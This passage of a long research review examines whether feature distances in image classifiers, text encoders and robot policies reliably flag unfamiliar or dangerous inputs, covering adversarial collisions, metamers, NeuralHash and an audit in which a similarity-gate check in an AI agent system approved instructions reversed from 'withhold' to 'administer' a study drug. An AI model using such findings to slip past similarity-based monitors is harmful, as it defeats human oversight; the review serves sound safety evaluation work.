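That description is wrong for most image networks if it refers to all possible inputs. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that no function with fewer outputs than inputs can be bi-Lipschitz. A bi-Lipschitz function must be continuous and reversible, which a theorem of topology rules out when the number of dimensions falls. ResNet-50 turns 150,528 color values into 2,048 features, so spectral normalization cannot give it a positive lower constant. The guarantee for residual blocks holds only if every block has as many outputs as inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues cite Smith and colleagues to support the claim that spectral normalization leads to the bi-Lipschitz condition, but this result contradicts the claim for the networks Mukhoti and colleagues used.

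In a separate argument, Smith and colleagues show how to find collapsed pairs by taking many tiny steps in the directions that Xu and colleagues counted, where each step leaves the features almost unchanged. For example, the feature f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂² equals 1 at (1, 0), and a step of length ε at right angles to the line from the origin raises it by exactly ε². A hundred such steps of length 0.01, always turning the same way, end about 0.96 from the start but raise f by only 0.01. With a thousand steps of length 0.001, the distance is about the same and f rises by 0.001. By taking more and smaller steps, we can make the change in f as small as we like while ending about as far from the start.

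Natural photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images, and a network might preserve distances within that part. The theorem doesn't rule this out, and Liu and colleagues note that a mapping can approximately preserve distances even when it sharply reduces the number of dimensions. For example, a function that keeps only x₁ preserves distances perfectly between points on the line x₂ = 0. But it can't distinguish a point off that line from the point on the line with the same x₁, and unfamiliar inputs are the most likely to lie outside the space of ordinary photographs.

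The theory requires the limit on how much g can stretch distances to be below 1, but engineers often allow a factor of 3 to 6 because this improves accuracy. Any limit of 1 or more permits g(x) = −x, which makes the block's output, x + g(x), zero for every image.

Smith and colleagues looked for another explanation of the good results. Image networks shrink their input by downsampling, which amounts to processing the image and then keeping only some of the pixels, such as every second one. Keeping every second pixel turns a row with the values 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 into 1, 1, 1, 1, the same result as for an all-white row. Fine patterns like this are called high-frequency content, and gradual changes across an image are called low-frequency content. Downsampling can destroy differences in high-frequency content, but it preserves differences in low-frequency content if the network first filters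 out detail too fine for the smaller image.

They prove that a residual block with α below 1 keeps a minimum distance between blurred versions of two images if low frequencies dominate the difference between the images. This result extends to the whole network only if low frequencies also dominate the differences at later layers. In networks trained on small pictures of clothing, low frequencies dominated 86% of the differences between input images, but only 18% to 51% of the differences at later layers when α was below 1. Even so, g shrank low-frequency distances in every case tested in those networks, as the proof requires.

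On ordinary images, the same property held in at least 85% of cases when the limit was as high as 9, and in at least 86% without normalization. This is consistent with the good average results, but makes it less clear how much normalization contributed to them.

Smith and colleagues got a different result when they searched deliberately for distant images with similar features. They took repeated random steps from an image, removing from each step the part that would have changed the distance in feature space. This produced images far from the original with very similar features, even when the search could make only low-frequency changes. Low-pass filters between the network's blocks made the low-frequency search fail, but they reduced accuracy considerably, and changes in fine detail could still produce distant images with similar features. A network can therefore preserve distances between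 all the photographs in a test set even though an optimizer can find other images whose distances it does not preserve.

### Do small constants cause collapse?

Franchi and colleagues argue that limiting a network's Lipschitz constant can itself increase collapse. They use a result about a function f that outputs one number and stretches distances by a factor of at most K. If the inputs X follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction, then

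P(|f(X) − E f(X)| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−t² / 2K²σ²)

where E f(X) is the average output. The smaller K is, the more tightly the outputs cluster around their average, and Franchi and colleagues equate this clustering with feature collapse. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, restate the argument as a theorem.

The inequality is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. With σ = 1 and K = 1, the chance of an output more than 2 from the average is at most 0.27. If we multiply every output by 0.1, K becomes 0.1, and the same bound applies to outputs more than 0.2 from the average. But the distances for unfamiliar inputs shrink by the same factor, as does a threshold that keeps 95% of familiar data, so the rule accepts exactly the same inputs as before.

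Collapse depends on how unevenly a network shrinks distances, which K alone doesn't measure. In a residual block, a smaller constant α for g reduces the possible distortion. With α = 0.1, the block changes every distance by at most 10%, while with α = 0.9 it could shrink one distance to a tenth and nearly double another.

The argument is somewhat convincing when a later layer uses a fixed scale. In SNGP's output layer, the similarity between two inputs is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between their features. At d = 1 the similarity is 0.61, but if a constraint on the earlier layers reduced d to 0.1, it would be 0.995, and the layer would barely distinguish the two inputs.

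Franchi and colleagues' own experiments give mixed evidence. On CIFAR-10, adding a Lipschitz constraint to an ordinary network raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.803 to 0.840, the opposite of what the argument predicts. In a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, the constraint lowered the AUROC from 0.862 to 0.842. But it also reduced the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 68.9% to 54.0%, so the poorer detection may simply reflect that the network had become much worse at its main task.

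Both groups drop the constraint and instead have the network compare its features with a set of learned reference vectors. In Franchi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, this gave an AUROC of 0.872 with 128 vectors but 0.813 with 32. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees their features will keep familiar and unfamiliar inputs apart. Zhang and colleagues call their features distance-preserving, but they prove only an upper bound, which a constant function also satisfies.

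### Preserving the wrong distance

A more serious objection is that even a network that satisfies both sides of the condition perfectly may preserve the wrong kind of distance. For images, the distance is normally the difference in pixel values, which is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed.

Suppose a 224 × 224 pixel training photograph shows a distant traffic light covering 3 × 3 pixels. Brightening the whole scene slightly, by adding 10 to every color value, moves the image about 3,880 units in pixel distance. Changing the light from red to green, with each of its 27 color values changing by 100, moves the image only about 520 units. With L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 3, the brighter photograph's features must be at least 1,940 units from the original's, while the green-light photograph's features can be at most 1,560 units away. If the original is the only training photograph nearby,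 any distance threshold that accepts the harmless brightening must also accept the dangerous change from red to green.

In this example, the bi-Lipschitz condition guarantees the error. It does so whenever a harmless change that the system must accept is more than L₂/L₁ times as large as a dangerous one, because the upper constant prevents the network from giving the dangerous change enough weight. Adversarial training has a related effect, since it teaches a network to ignore small changes.

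The distance-preserving condition applies the same two constants to every input change of a given size, so it can't treat meaningful and meaningless changes differently. Liu and colleagues expected it to preserve differences in meaning rather than in pixels, arguing that the upper constant suppresses meaningless changes and the lower one protects meaningful ones. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) defines the input distance as one that reflects meaningful differences. For two sentences, it would measure similarity in meaning rather than the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. Preserving such a distance would be useful, but spectral normalization doesn't provide one. It limits how far each layer can stretch the ordinary Euclidean distance between lists of numbers.

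Franchi and colleagues add that in high dimensions most examples are almost equally far apart. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If two vectors of that length contain independent random values with a standard deviation of 1, the distance between them averages about 78, with a standard deviation of only about 1. Photographs have much more structure than random vectors, but the example shows how poorly Euclidean distance can indicate which inputs are alike.

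### How much a lower bound excludes

Defenders of the condition can reply that a lower bound still prevents distant inputs from having identical features, which would exclude several of the constructed images. Sabour and colleagues' altered photographs stay close to one photograph in pixels but nearly match the features of a quite different one. A network couldn't produce that match if the constant in its lower bound were large enough. The same should apply to metamers that look like noise, if they are far in pixel distance from the photographs they match.

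The guarantee weakens as the ratio of the two constants, L₂/L₁, grows. If the system must accept every input within a distance r of a training example, its threshold must be at least L₂r, because the features of those inputs can be that far from the example's features. With a threshold of L₂r, the lower bound guarantees only that every accepted input lies within (L₂/L₁)r of some training example. If L₁ is 0.5 and L₂ is 3, that distance is 6r.

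For ten residual blocks with α = 0.5, the ratio is 3¹⁰, or 59,049. If r is 1% of the largest possible distance between two images, the guaranteed radius is about 590 times that distance, so the guarantee excludes no images. A real network may preserve distances much better than this worst case, but the guarantee doesn't show that it does.

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, achieve tighter control with a network whose two constants the designer chooses directly. The network's output is the gradient of a function whose curvature stays between two limits. In one dimension, the output is a curve whose slope always stays between two values, such as 0.5 and 3. In a test with the line y = 50x, their network fitted the line perfectly once the permitted constant reached 50, while a network with spectral normalization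 needed a limit of about 100.

Smith and colleagues' theorem does not apply to this design because its basic form has as many output features as input values. A color photograph of 224 × 224 pixels would have 150,528 features. The network must also solve a small optimization problem for each input.

As the constants tighten and L₂/L₁ approaches 1, feature distance approaches a constant multiple of pixel distance, which learned features were supposed to improve on. A photograph shifted sideways by a few pixels may then count as unfamiliar, although it shows the same scene. Looser constants let the network learn to treat the shifted photograph as similar, but they weaken the guarantee against collisions.

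The condition is more useful when the input distance already tracks danger. Plaut and colleagues' local generalization assumption limits how much the probability of avoiding catastrophe can fall when an agent uses the mentor's action from a nearby situation. If the assumption holds for distances between inputs with constant L, and φ has a lower constant L₁, then

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ ≤ (L/L₁) ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

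With L = 2 and L₁ = 0.5, using the mentor's action from a situation 0.01 away in feature distance lowers the probability by at most 0.04. This might work for a machine that reads a few well-chosen measurements, such as temperature, pressure and toxin level, each scaled by how much a change matters. It doesn't work for the traffic light photograph, where changing nine pixels switches the right action from stopping to driving on.

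## Training for robustness, for richer features or for human similarity judgements

Spectral normalization limits how far a network can stretch distances, but it can't give the color of a traffic light more weight than the brightness of the whole scene. Researchers have tried to influence which differences a network represents by training it on deliberately altered images, training it to imitate a more broadly trained network, and fitting its features to people's judgments about which images are alike.

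### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the adjustable numbers θ that minimize the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst nearby version of each image:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training image with label y, δ is a change to its pixels, ε is the largest change allowed, L is the loss, and E is the average over training images. Each training step searches for the δ that raises the loss most, then adjusts θ to lower the loss on x + δ. Unlike the bi-Lipschitz condition, this objective sets no minimum distance between the features of different images.

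Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on faint clues. Suppose a pattern adds 0.001 to each of 10,000 pixel values in every dog photograph and subtracts 0.001 from the same values in every cat photograph. Turning the dog pattern into the cat pattern changes each value by 0.002, a Euclidean distance of 0.002 × √10,000 = 0.2. If ε is 0.5, the search can reverse the pattern in any training image, so a network that relies on it will have a high loss. The shape of the ears remains a useful clue because altering it takes a much larger change.

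Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained ResNet-50 networks with and without adversarial training. They then used the same kind of search as Sabour and colleagues, changing one photograph to match a second one's features at the next-to-last layer. The result still looked like the first photograph when they used the ordinary network, but it resembled the second, though not exactly, when they used the adversarially trained one.

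They then limited how far the image could move from its starting point. The ordinary network's features came close to the target's after only a small change to the image. In the robust network, the search couldn't match the target's features until the limit was much larger than the ε used in training. The resulting images also resembled the target when the target's class was missing from the training data.

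This is good evidence against one kind of collision, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for it directly. But they judged the resemblance by eye. When Feather and colleagues tested people, they found a smaller benefit, since late-stage metamers from adversarially trained networks were still harder to recognize than photographs. Engstrom and colleagues' search also tried to match the features of a different photograph, so it didn't look for small changes to an image that alter its meaning.

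### When the permitted change is too large

Adversarial training assumes that no change within ε alters what the image shows. Suppose the training procedure may change any 10 pixels of a handwritten digit. The assumption holds for a particular 0 that needs 20 changed pixels to become an 8, but fails for a particular 1 that becomes a 7 with a bar of 6 pixels. The search for changes that raise the loss will tend to find this bar, because a good network labels the result 7 while the training label is still 1. The next adjustment then pushes the network toward labeling the 7 as a 1.

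Lowering the limit to 5 pixels would prevent this error, but the network would no longer learn to ignore 10 meaningless specks on the 0. A single limit can therefore be too large for one image and too small for another.

Choosing a separate limit for each image doesn't solve the problem either. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which replacing a tennis ball with a strawberry moves a photograph 23.2 units in Euclidean distance, while a nearly invisible change moves it 24.3 units. Any limit large enough to include the harmless change therefore also includes the replacement.

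The problem would disappear if we had a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance and one labeled example of each class, we could classify any new image correctly by giving it the label of the closest example.

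### Digits that people relabel and robust networks don't

The same five researchers wrote both papers and tested whether robust networks ignore meaningful changes. They used handwritten digits because strong robustness was achievable only on those images at the time.

A program altered digits by first searching the training set for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then copied over only some of the pixels that differed. Successful changes altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. A second version could change every pixel, but by no more than 0.3 or 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. None of these methods used the networks under test.

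Forty people each labeled 100 digits, half unaltered. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. This is a reasonable standard, since everyone agreed on the label for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. The program succeeded on 55 of 100 digits when it changed a few pixels, on 21 when it could change each pixel by up to 0.3, and on 37 when the limit was 0.4. The researcher working by hand succeeded on 88% of digits with the same 0.4 limit.

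Tramèr and colleagues report 55 digits with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107. The figure of 55 may be too high, since the text of the 2019 paper gives 48, which brings the total to 100.

The researchers then checked how often each network gave successfully altered digits the same new labels that people did. Binary-ABS is a robust classifier that first turns each pixel black or white.

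| Network | A few pixels changed | Each pixel by up to 0.3 | Each pixel by up to 0.4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, up to 0.3 per pixel | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean distance up to 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

All the networks labeled 99% of unaltered digits correctly. The middle column covers only about 21 digits, so the ordinary network's 33% is seven digits. In the 2019 paper, the ordinary network scored 54% in the first column and 0% in the second, no better than several robust ones. The ordinary network's advantage therefore depends on which ordinary network is used.

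Tramèr and colleagues avoided this problem by training a series of networks against steadily larger pixel changes, from 0 to 0.4. The larger the change a network was trained to resist, the less often it agreed with people on the altered digits. Even networks trained against changes below 0.1 agreed less often than one without adversarial training.

The researchers also tested a network whose designers had proved that, for at least 87% of test digits, it would give the correct original label after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits the program had altered within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but keeping the original label is a mistake when the change makes people see a different digit.

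### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

A network can ignore the property that defines a class and still do well on ordinary test data if another clue is nearly as reliable. In this digit collection, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8, though it isn't what makes a digit an 8.

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose the value x₁ is 0.5 or −0.5 and its sign determines the true class. A second value, x₂, is 1 or −1 and matches that sign in 99% of the data. A classifier that uses only x₂ is 99% accurate, and no change smaller than 1 can reverse its answer. But changing x₁ by 0.6 can reverse the true class without changing the classifier's answer. They suggest that collecting and cleaning data can create features like x₂ by removing the rare cases where x₁ and x₂ disagree.

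Their partial remedy adds small rotations and shifts to the changes used in adversarial training, so that the network can't rely as much on clues that depend on exact pixel positions. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often, but those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

These experiments compared labels, not feature distances. Tramèr and colleagues point out that their result implies nothing about a network's feature layers, so it doesn't contradict Engstrom and colleagues. A robust network might give an altered digit its original label even though the digit's features had moved outside the familiar region.

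But one simple defense does give some different images exactly the same features. It turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black before the image enters the network. Most pixels in these digits are already close to 0 or 1, so accuracy hardly suffers, and the network ignores nearly all changes smaller than 0.5. Jacobsen and colleagues show that adding gray strokes to a 1 can make people see a 4. If the strokes have a brightness of 0.49, the defense erases them before the network processes the image. The two images then have identical features at every layer, so any feature distance between them is zero.

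The evidence for ordinary photographs is less direct. According to Tramèr and colleagues, some CIFAR-10 defenses already train against changes of 32 out of 255 color levels, and other researchers had used changes of that size to turn images of one class gradually into another.

More recent networks also fall well short of human judgment. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares 17 top-ranked robust networks with people on 1,008 stimuli. The networks' binary judgments matched people's 60.7% to 73.2% of the time. The estimated ceiling, which allows for disagreement among people, was 85.9% to 88.1%. The more robust networks were not closer to people. This fits Feather and colleagues' finding that greater robustness among adversarially trained networks did not reliably make metamers easier to recognize. Since all 17 networks were robust, the comparison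 doesn't show whether adversarial training brings a network closer to people than ordinary training does.

### Learning from a more broadly trained network

Adversarial training still gives a network no reason to keep properties that don't help predict the labels.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, try to correct this in networks trained on a single kind of image, the setting of their earlier theorem on domain feature collapse. They describe the problem through the covariance of the features, which has two parts:

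Σ = Σ_between + Σ_within

The first part describes how the class averages differ from one another, and the second describes how images within each class differ. With C classes, the averages can differ in at most C − 1 independent directions. For example, three averages always lie in a single plane. Ordinary training tends to shrink the differences within classes, so almost all the variation lies in the few directions in which the class averages differ.

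Yang and colleagues measure this concentration with the effective rank, exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is direction i's share of the total variance. Two equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. For a network trained on six kinds of colon tissue, the effective rank was 5.2, close to the number of classes. It was also close for five of the other seven image collections, but not for rocks and garbage, whose classes contain very varied images.

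They also argue mathematically that this concentration makes distances insensitive to new domains. If unfamiliar features resemble familiar ones in the class directions and extend only slightly outside them, the two groups will have similar nearest-neighbor distances. But a small difference doesn't necessarily prevent detection. If familiar images had distances of about 0.001 and unfamiliar ones about 0.1, a threshold of 0.01 would separate them perfectly. In 38 of 40 tests with ordinary training, the features of unfamiliar images extended further outside the class directions on average than those of familiar images. So the networks still carried some information about the domain, though it was often too weak for the detectors to use well.

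Their remedy, teacher-guided training, gives the network a second task. The teacher is DINOv2, whose weights stay fixed. For each training image, the method takes the teacher's features, subtracts their overall average and removes the directions in which the class averages differ. Suppose the overall average is zero and two classes have the averages (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). An image with the teacher features (1.2, 0.3, −0.5) is then left with (0, 0.3, −0.5), which describes aspects of the image other than its class, such as its style.

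A small additional network predicts the remainder from the features of the network in training, called the student. The student's loss is

L = L_class + λ · (1 − cos(prediction, remainder))

where L_class is the usual classification loss, the cosine measures how closely the prediction points in the right direction, and λ is 1 in the main experiments. To reduce the second term, the student has to keep information that the labels don't require. After training, engineers discard the teacher and the small network, so using the student takes no extra computation.

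The table shows results for the Mahalanobis distance, averaged over the eight collections. The paper's error rate is the share of familiar images that the detector wrongly rejects when its threshold is set to detect 95% of unfamiliar images. The usual FPR95 reverses the roles of the two groups.

| Features | Images from other domains | New classes from the same domain |
|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.6% | 70.1% |
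| ResNet-50, teacher-guided training | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| DINOv2, further ordinary training | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2, further teacher-guided training | 21.5% | 64.2% |
| DINOv2, original features | 1.1% | 81.2% |

Teacher-guided training nearly halved ResNet-50's error on other domains and helped with new classes. It mostly preserved classification accuracy, but accuracy on yoga poses fell by 4.1 percentage points. The benefit was much smaller when the student was itself a DINOv2 network, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the teacher and student being too similar. A loss that pulls images of the same class together, which had helped Sun and colleagues on ImageNet, did worse than ordinary training here, with errors of 32.0% and 80.8%.

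As in the domain-filtering experiments, DINOv2's original features were the best at detecting other domains and the worst at detecting new classes, so an engineer with enough compute to run DINOv2 on every input would do better to keep it as a separate first check. For new classes, even the best detector in the table has to reject more than half of the familiar images to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Yang and colleagues consider this problem largely unsolved.

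All these results come from ordinary image collections. The second task only encourages the student to preserve differences that the teacher represents in the training images, and doesn't involve images built to match their features. Feather and colleagues' metamers for networks trained without labels give little reason to expect that broader training alone would prevent such matches. Lukas and colleagues' results for several networks at once were more encouraging, but not for ordinary vision transformers.

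### Fitting features to human judgments

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) trains networks on people's judgments of similarity. It starts with THINGS, a public dataset of 1,854 object photographs. Participants saw three photographs at a time and picked the odd one out. The dataset contains 4.7 million responses from 12,340 people, according to the 2024 preprint by Muttenthaler and colleagues. Because people often disagree on this task, even an ideal model could predict only about 66.7% of the choices, compared with 33.3% by guessing.

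The researchers first adjusted a teacher called SigLIP, a network trained on images paired with text. They left the network itself unchanged and learned a matrix W and a vector b that turn its features x into Wx + b. The similarity S of two images is the dot product of their new features. For images i, j and k, the model gives the probability that i and j are the most similar pair as

P(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk))

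If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusted W and b so that these probabilities matched an estimate of how people's answers divide among the three pairs, so the teacher also learned which choices people find difficult. A penalty kept W from distorting the original features too much. The teacher's accuracy at predicting people's choices rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.

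Next, the teacher produced probabilities for ten million sets of three ImageNet images, two from one cluster of similar images and one from another. Student networks trained to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

To test the students, the researchers collected new judgments from 473 people. When the three images came from broadly different categories, a standard vision transformer's agreement with the majority rose from 36.1% to 67.7%. A single person agreed with the majority of the others 61.9% of the time. For finer distinctions within a category, the network's agreement rose from 46.0% to 60.0%. The original network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colors, textures or backgrounds, while the new features placed them closer to other animals.

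The students also did better on tests in which the training and test images show different subgroups of the same categories. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

These tests measure whether a network labels difficult images correctly, not whether feature distance identifies them as unfamiliar. The same training could improve one and worsen the other. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that it tends to move images from the same category closer together and images from very different categories further apart. A detector trained on fish might therefore reject furniture more reliably but accept more unknown kinds of fish. The better agreement on fine distinctions suggests that it may not accept more unknown fish, but only a detection test could show whether it does.

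ImageNet-A is also a fixed set of photographs, so good results on it don't show that a network would withstand a search. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that earlier evaluations had overestimated robustness, so the standard test is now AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. Muttenthaler and colleagues' main results come from natural images and don't include a search for collisions.

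The first step of their method can't remove exact collisions, because it only transforms SigLIP's existing features. The second step could separate the colliding images, because it changes the students. But it trains them on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so it doesn't directly penalize a student for giving a dog photograph and a noise-like image nearly the same features. Adversarial training does include altered images, but only ones close to the training photographs.

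People's answers also depend on what the researchers ask. Asking people to pick the odd one out reveals little about danger, as Goodman's glasses of water and acid illustrate. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores the context of a judgment, that people and cultures may differ, and that copying human judgment perfectly may not always be desirable. Researchers could instead ask which of three objects needs different handling. Training on those answers might teach a network to separate a kitchen knife from a spoon, though it wouldn't help with dangers that aren't visible in a photograph.

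## Feature distances in language models, robot policies and matching systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, but engineers also use learned distances to compare texts, match photographs and monitor robots. A text encoder turns a sentence or document into a list of numbers called an embedding, which plays the part of φ(x). Engineers usually compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For embeddings u and v of length 1,

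‖u − v‖² = 2(1 − cos(u, v))

so a cutoff on similarity is also a cutoff on distance. A similarity of 0.60 corresponds to a distance of 0.89, and a similarity of 0.96 to a distance of 0.28.

### Unrelated texts and images that match

In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) used full access to language models of the time to build unrelated texts that the models scored as similar to a given text. These texts, called collisions, scored below zero on a separate similarity measure, while genuine matches scored above zero.

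The dialogue test is the most relevant to feature distances, because one of its models embeds the conversation and each possible reply separately, then compares the embeddings. An unrelated text ranked first 99.8% of the time when it could be gibberish and 86.0% of the time when it had to read fairly naturally. Models that detect paraphrases were also easy to mislead, but they read both texts together instead of comparing separate embeddings.

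The collisions depended on the model, as they did with images. Between 39% and 77% of them also worked on a second model derived from the same pretrained network, but none of those built for a model based on BERT worked on one based on RoBERTa, a different pretrained network. Song and colleagues also tested a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. It removed gibberish while rejecting little real text, but removing 90% of the more natural dialogue collisions would have meant rejecting 93.8% of real dialogue too.

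In August 2021, Apple announced a system for detecting known child sexual abuse images among photos that users upload to iCloud. A neural network called NeuralHash would turn each photo into a short code, which the system would compare with the codes of known images. Within weeks, a developer had extracted a version of the network from Apple's operating systems, and researchers had produced visibly different images with the same code. Apple replied that this was not the final version, and that its design included a second check on its servers and human review before any report. Privacy groups had also objected to the plan as a whole. Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

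### Sentences with similar words and opposite meanings

An ordinary edit can also reverse a sentence's meaning without moving its embedding far. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audits a check in a working AI agent system that compares an instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their similarity is below 0.60. One instruction was "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". A version that began "Administer the study drug" scored 0.9608, so the check raised no alarm. It missed all 56 changes of meaning in the audit.

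A stricter cutoff would have helped very little. Similarities ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997 for the rewrites that changed the meaning and from 0.869 to 0.993 for the 15 faithful rewrites. Even when Frias chose the cutoff using the test data, the check classified at most 58% of cases correctly, averaged over the two groups, compared with 50% for guessing. It did worst on changed quantities and on instructions in which "must" had become "should". These rewrites were usually rated more similar to the original than the faithful ones were.

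Frias attributes this to how people write. Reversing an instruction may take a change of one word, while restating it faithfully can replace nearly all of them. One measure of overlap divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. "Withhold the drug" and "administer the drug" share two of four words, an overlap of 0.5. In Frias's test material, overlap with the original averaged about 0.72 for reversals and about 0.06 for full restatements. A score that depends mostly on wording will therefore rank the reversals as more similar to the original than the restatements.

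A fair test has to vary wording and meaning separately. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) uses sentences such as "the author was saved by the lawyer" and "the author saved the lawyer", which share their main words but reverse the roles. Frias built a similar set of instructions that included faithful and unfaithful versions with both high and low word overlap.

With overlap held constant, the AUROC for telling the two kinds apart ranged from 0.440 to 0.815 across nine encoder configurations. The audited system's encoder was near chance. Some encoders can detect reversals, though, since the two strongest scored between 0.79 and 0.90 at separating complete reversals from paraphrases with the same high overlap.

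That information was harder to use in a working check. The best cutoff typically differed by about 0.26 between texts that shared many words and texts that shared few. When Frias put one of the strongest encoders into the audited check, accuracy stayed at chance. A rule that also accounted for word overlap reached 75.0% accuracy on the texts used to develop the check, but only 53.3% on texts written separately.

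Common software tools had the same weakness. When two documents disagreed, a filter that removes redundant documents discarded the second one 20% to 90% of the time, depending on the encoder. These figures come from one researcher's test sets, which had only ten pairs per condition, all labeled by one person, so they may not hold for other kinds of text.

Negation causes similar errors in larger tests. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its own negation. The encoder gte-base gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Seven of the other eight encoders also put the negation closer, and one scored the two equally.

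The polar bear example is worse than average. Among sentence pairs that people rated as nearly equivalent, the encoders placed the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time. The negation was closer in 52% of cases when people rated the second sentence as only roughly similar, and in 99% when it was about something else. That last result is right for a search engine, since someone looking for research on polar bears and obesity wants both positive and negative findings, but it is dangerous for a check on instructions.

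The same problem can arise in a long sentence. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a sentence about grants had a similarity of 0.96 to a version that changed "may be available" to "may very well be available", and 0.98 to its own negation.

### Information that the distance underweights

An embedding may omit negation or give it too little weight, as with the burrito's toxin level. Suppose an embedding has three numbers, for topic, style and negation. A sentence is (1, 0, 0.1), its paraphrase is (1, 0.5, 0.1) and its negation is (1, 0, −0.1). The sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.90 to its paraphrase and 0.98 to its negation. If we multiply the third number by 10 in all three embeddings, these similarities become 0.94 and 0.

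Cao's remedy is similar. For each coordinate of the embedding, he calculates how much it contributes, on average over a set of examples, to making a sentence more similar to its paraphrase than to its negation. He then gives more weight to the coordinates that contribute most, without retraining the encoder. Cao reports that this significantly improves recognition of negation, but he recommends the new weights only for tasks where negation matters, because other tasks depend more on topic. An engineer therefore has to know in advance which differences are dangerous, as with the principal directions that Li and colleagues selected for images.

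*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found more direct evidence that a model comparing images with text had encoded negation, although its ordinary similarity score made poor use of it. Adding "not" to a description moved its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction across objects. Using that direction to rank images gave an AUROC of 0.70.

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 text encoders on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each paired with two answers that differed only in a number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the encoders placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Encoders built from large language models averaged 56%, compared with 51% for older designs. The best single result was 74.2%, for numbers such as 0.8, and the average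 for four-digit numbers was at chance.

Deng and colleagues conclude that encoders often fail to preserve numerical details. Their test doesn't quite show this, because an encoder could represent 20% and 5% differently and still not place 20% closer to "over 15%". But the failure is just as bad for someone who relies on the distance. Deng and colleagues give the example of two medical notes that differ only in blood pressure, which is 120/80 in one and 180/110 in the other.

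Text distances are better for detecting a new topic than for detecting a reversed instruction, which concerns the same drug and the same patients as the original. Liu and colleagues' test of BERT is an example of detecting new topics, since it used requests outside the services the model had learned.

### Hidden states in a robot policy

Some robots now run on vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are built from language models and turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies the hidden states, or internal features, of one such model, π₀.₅, on simulated tasks such as putting fruit on a plate.

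They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the hidden features, to estimate how much of the task's time remained. It accounted for 95% of the variation in that quantity (R² = 0.95). They then compared this estimate with the time that should have remained:

V(t) = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/T)

Here t is the time elapsed and T is the expected duration of the task. If a task normally takes 100 steps, 40% should remain after 60 steps. If the probe's estimate is 70%, V is 0.3, and the robot has probably stalled. The detector raises an alarm when V exceeds a threshold.

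Bhardwaj and colleagues created unfamiliar conditions by adding noise, blur, color changes or obstructions to the camera images partway through a task. The table compares AUROCs for their progress score, the Mahalanobis distance and SAFE-MLP, a small network that learns from examples of the unfamiliar conditions. "New tasks" are those the researchers left out when fitting the detectors.

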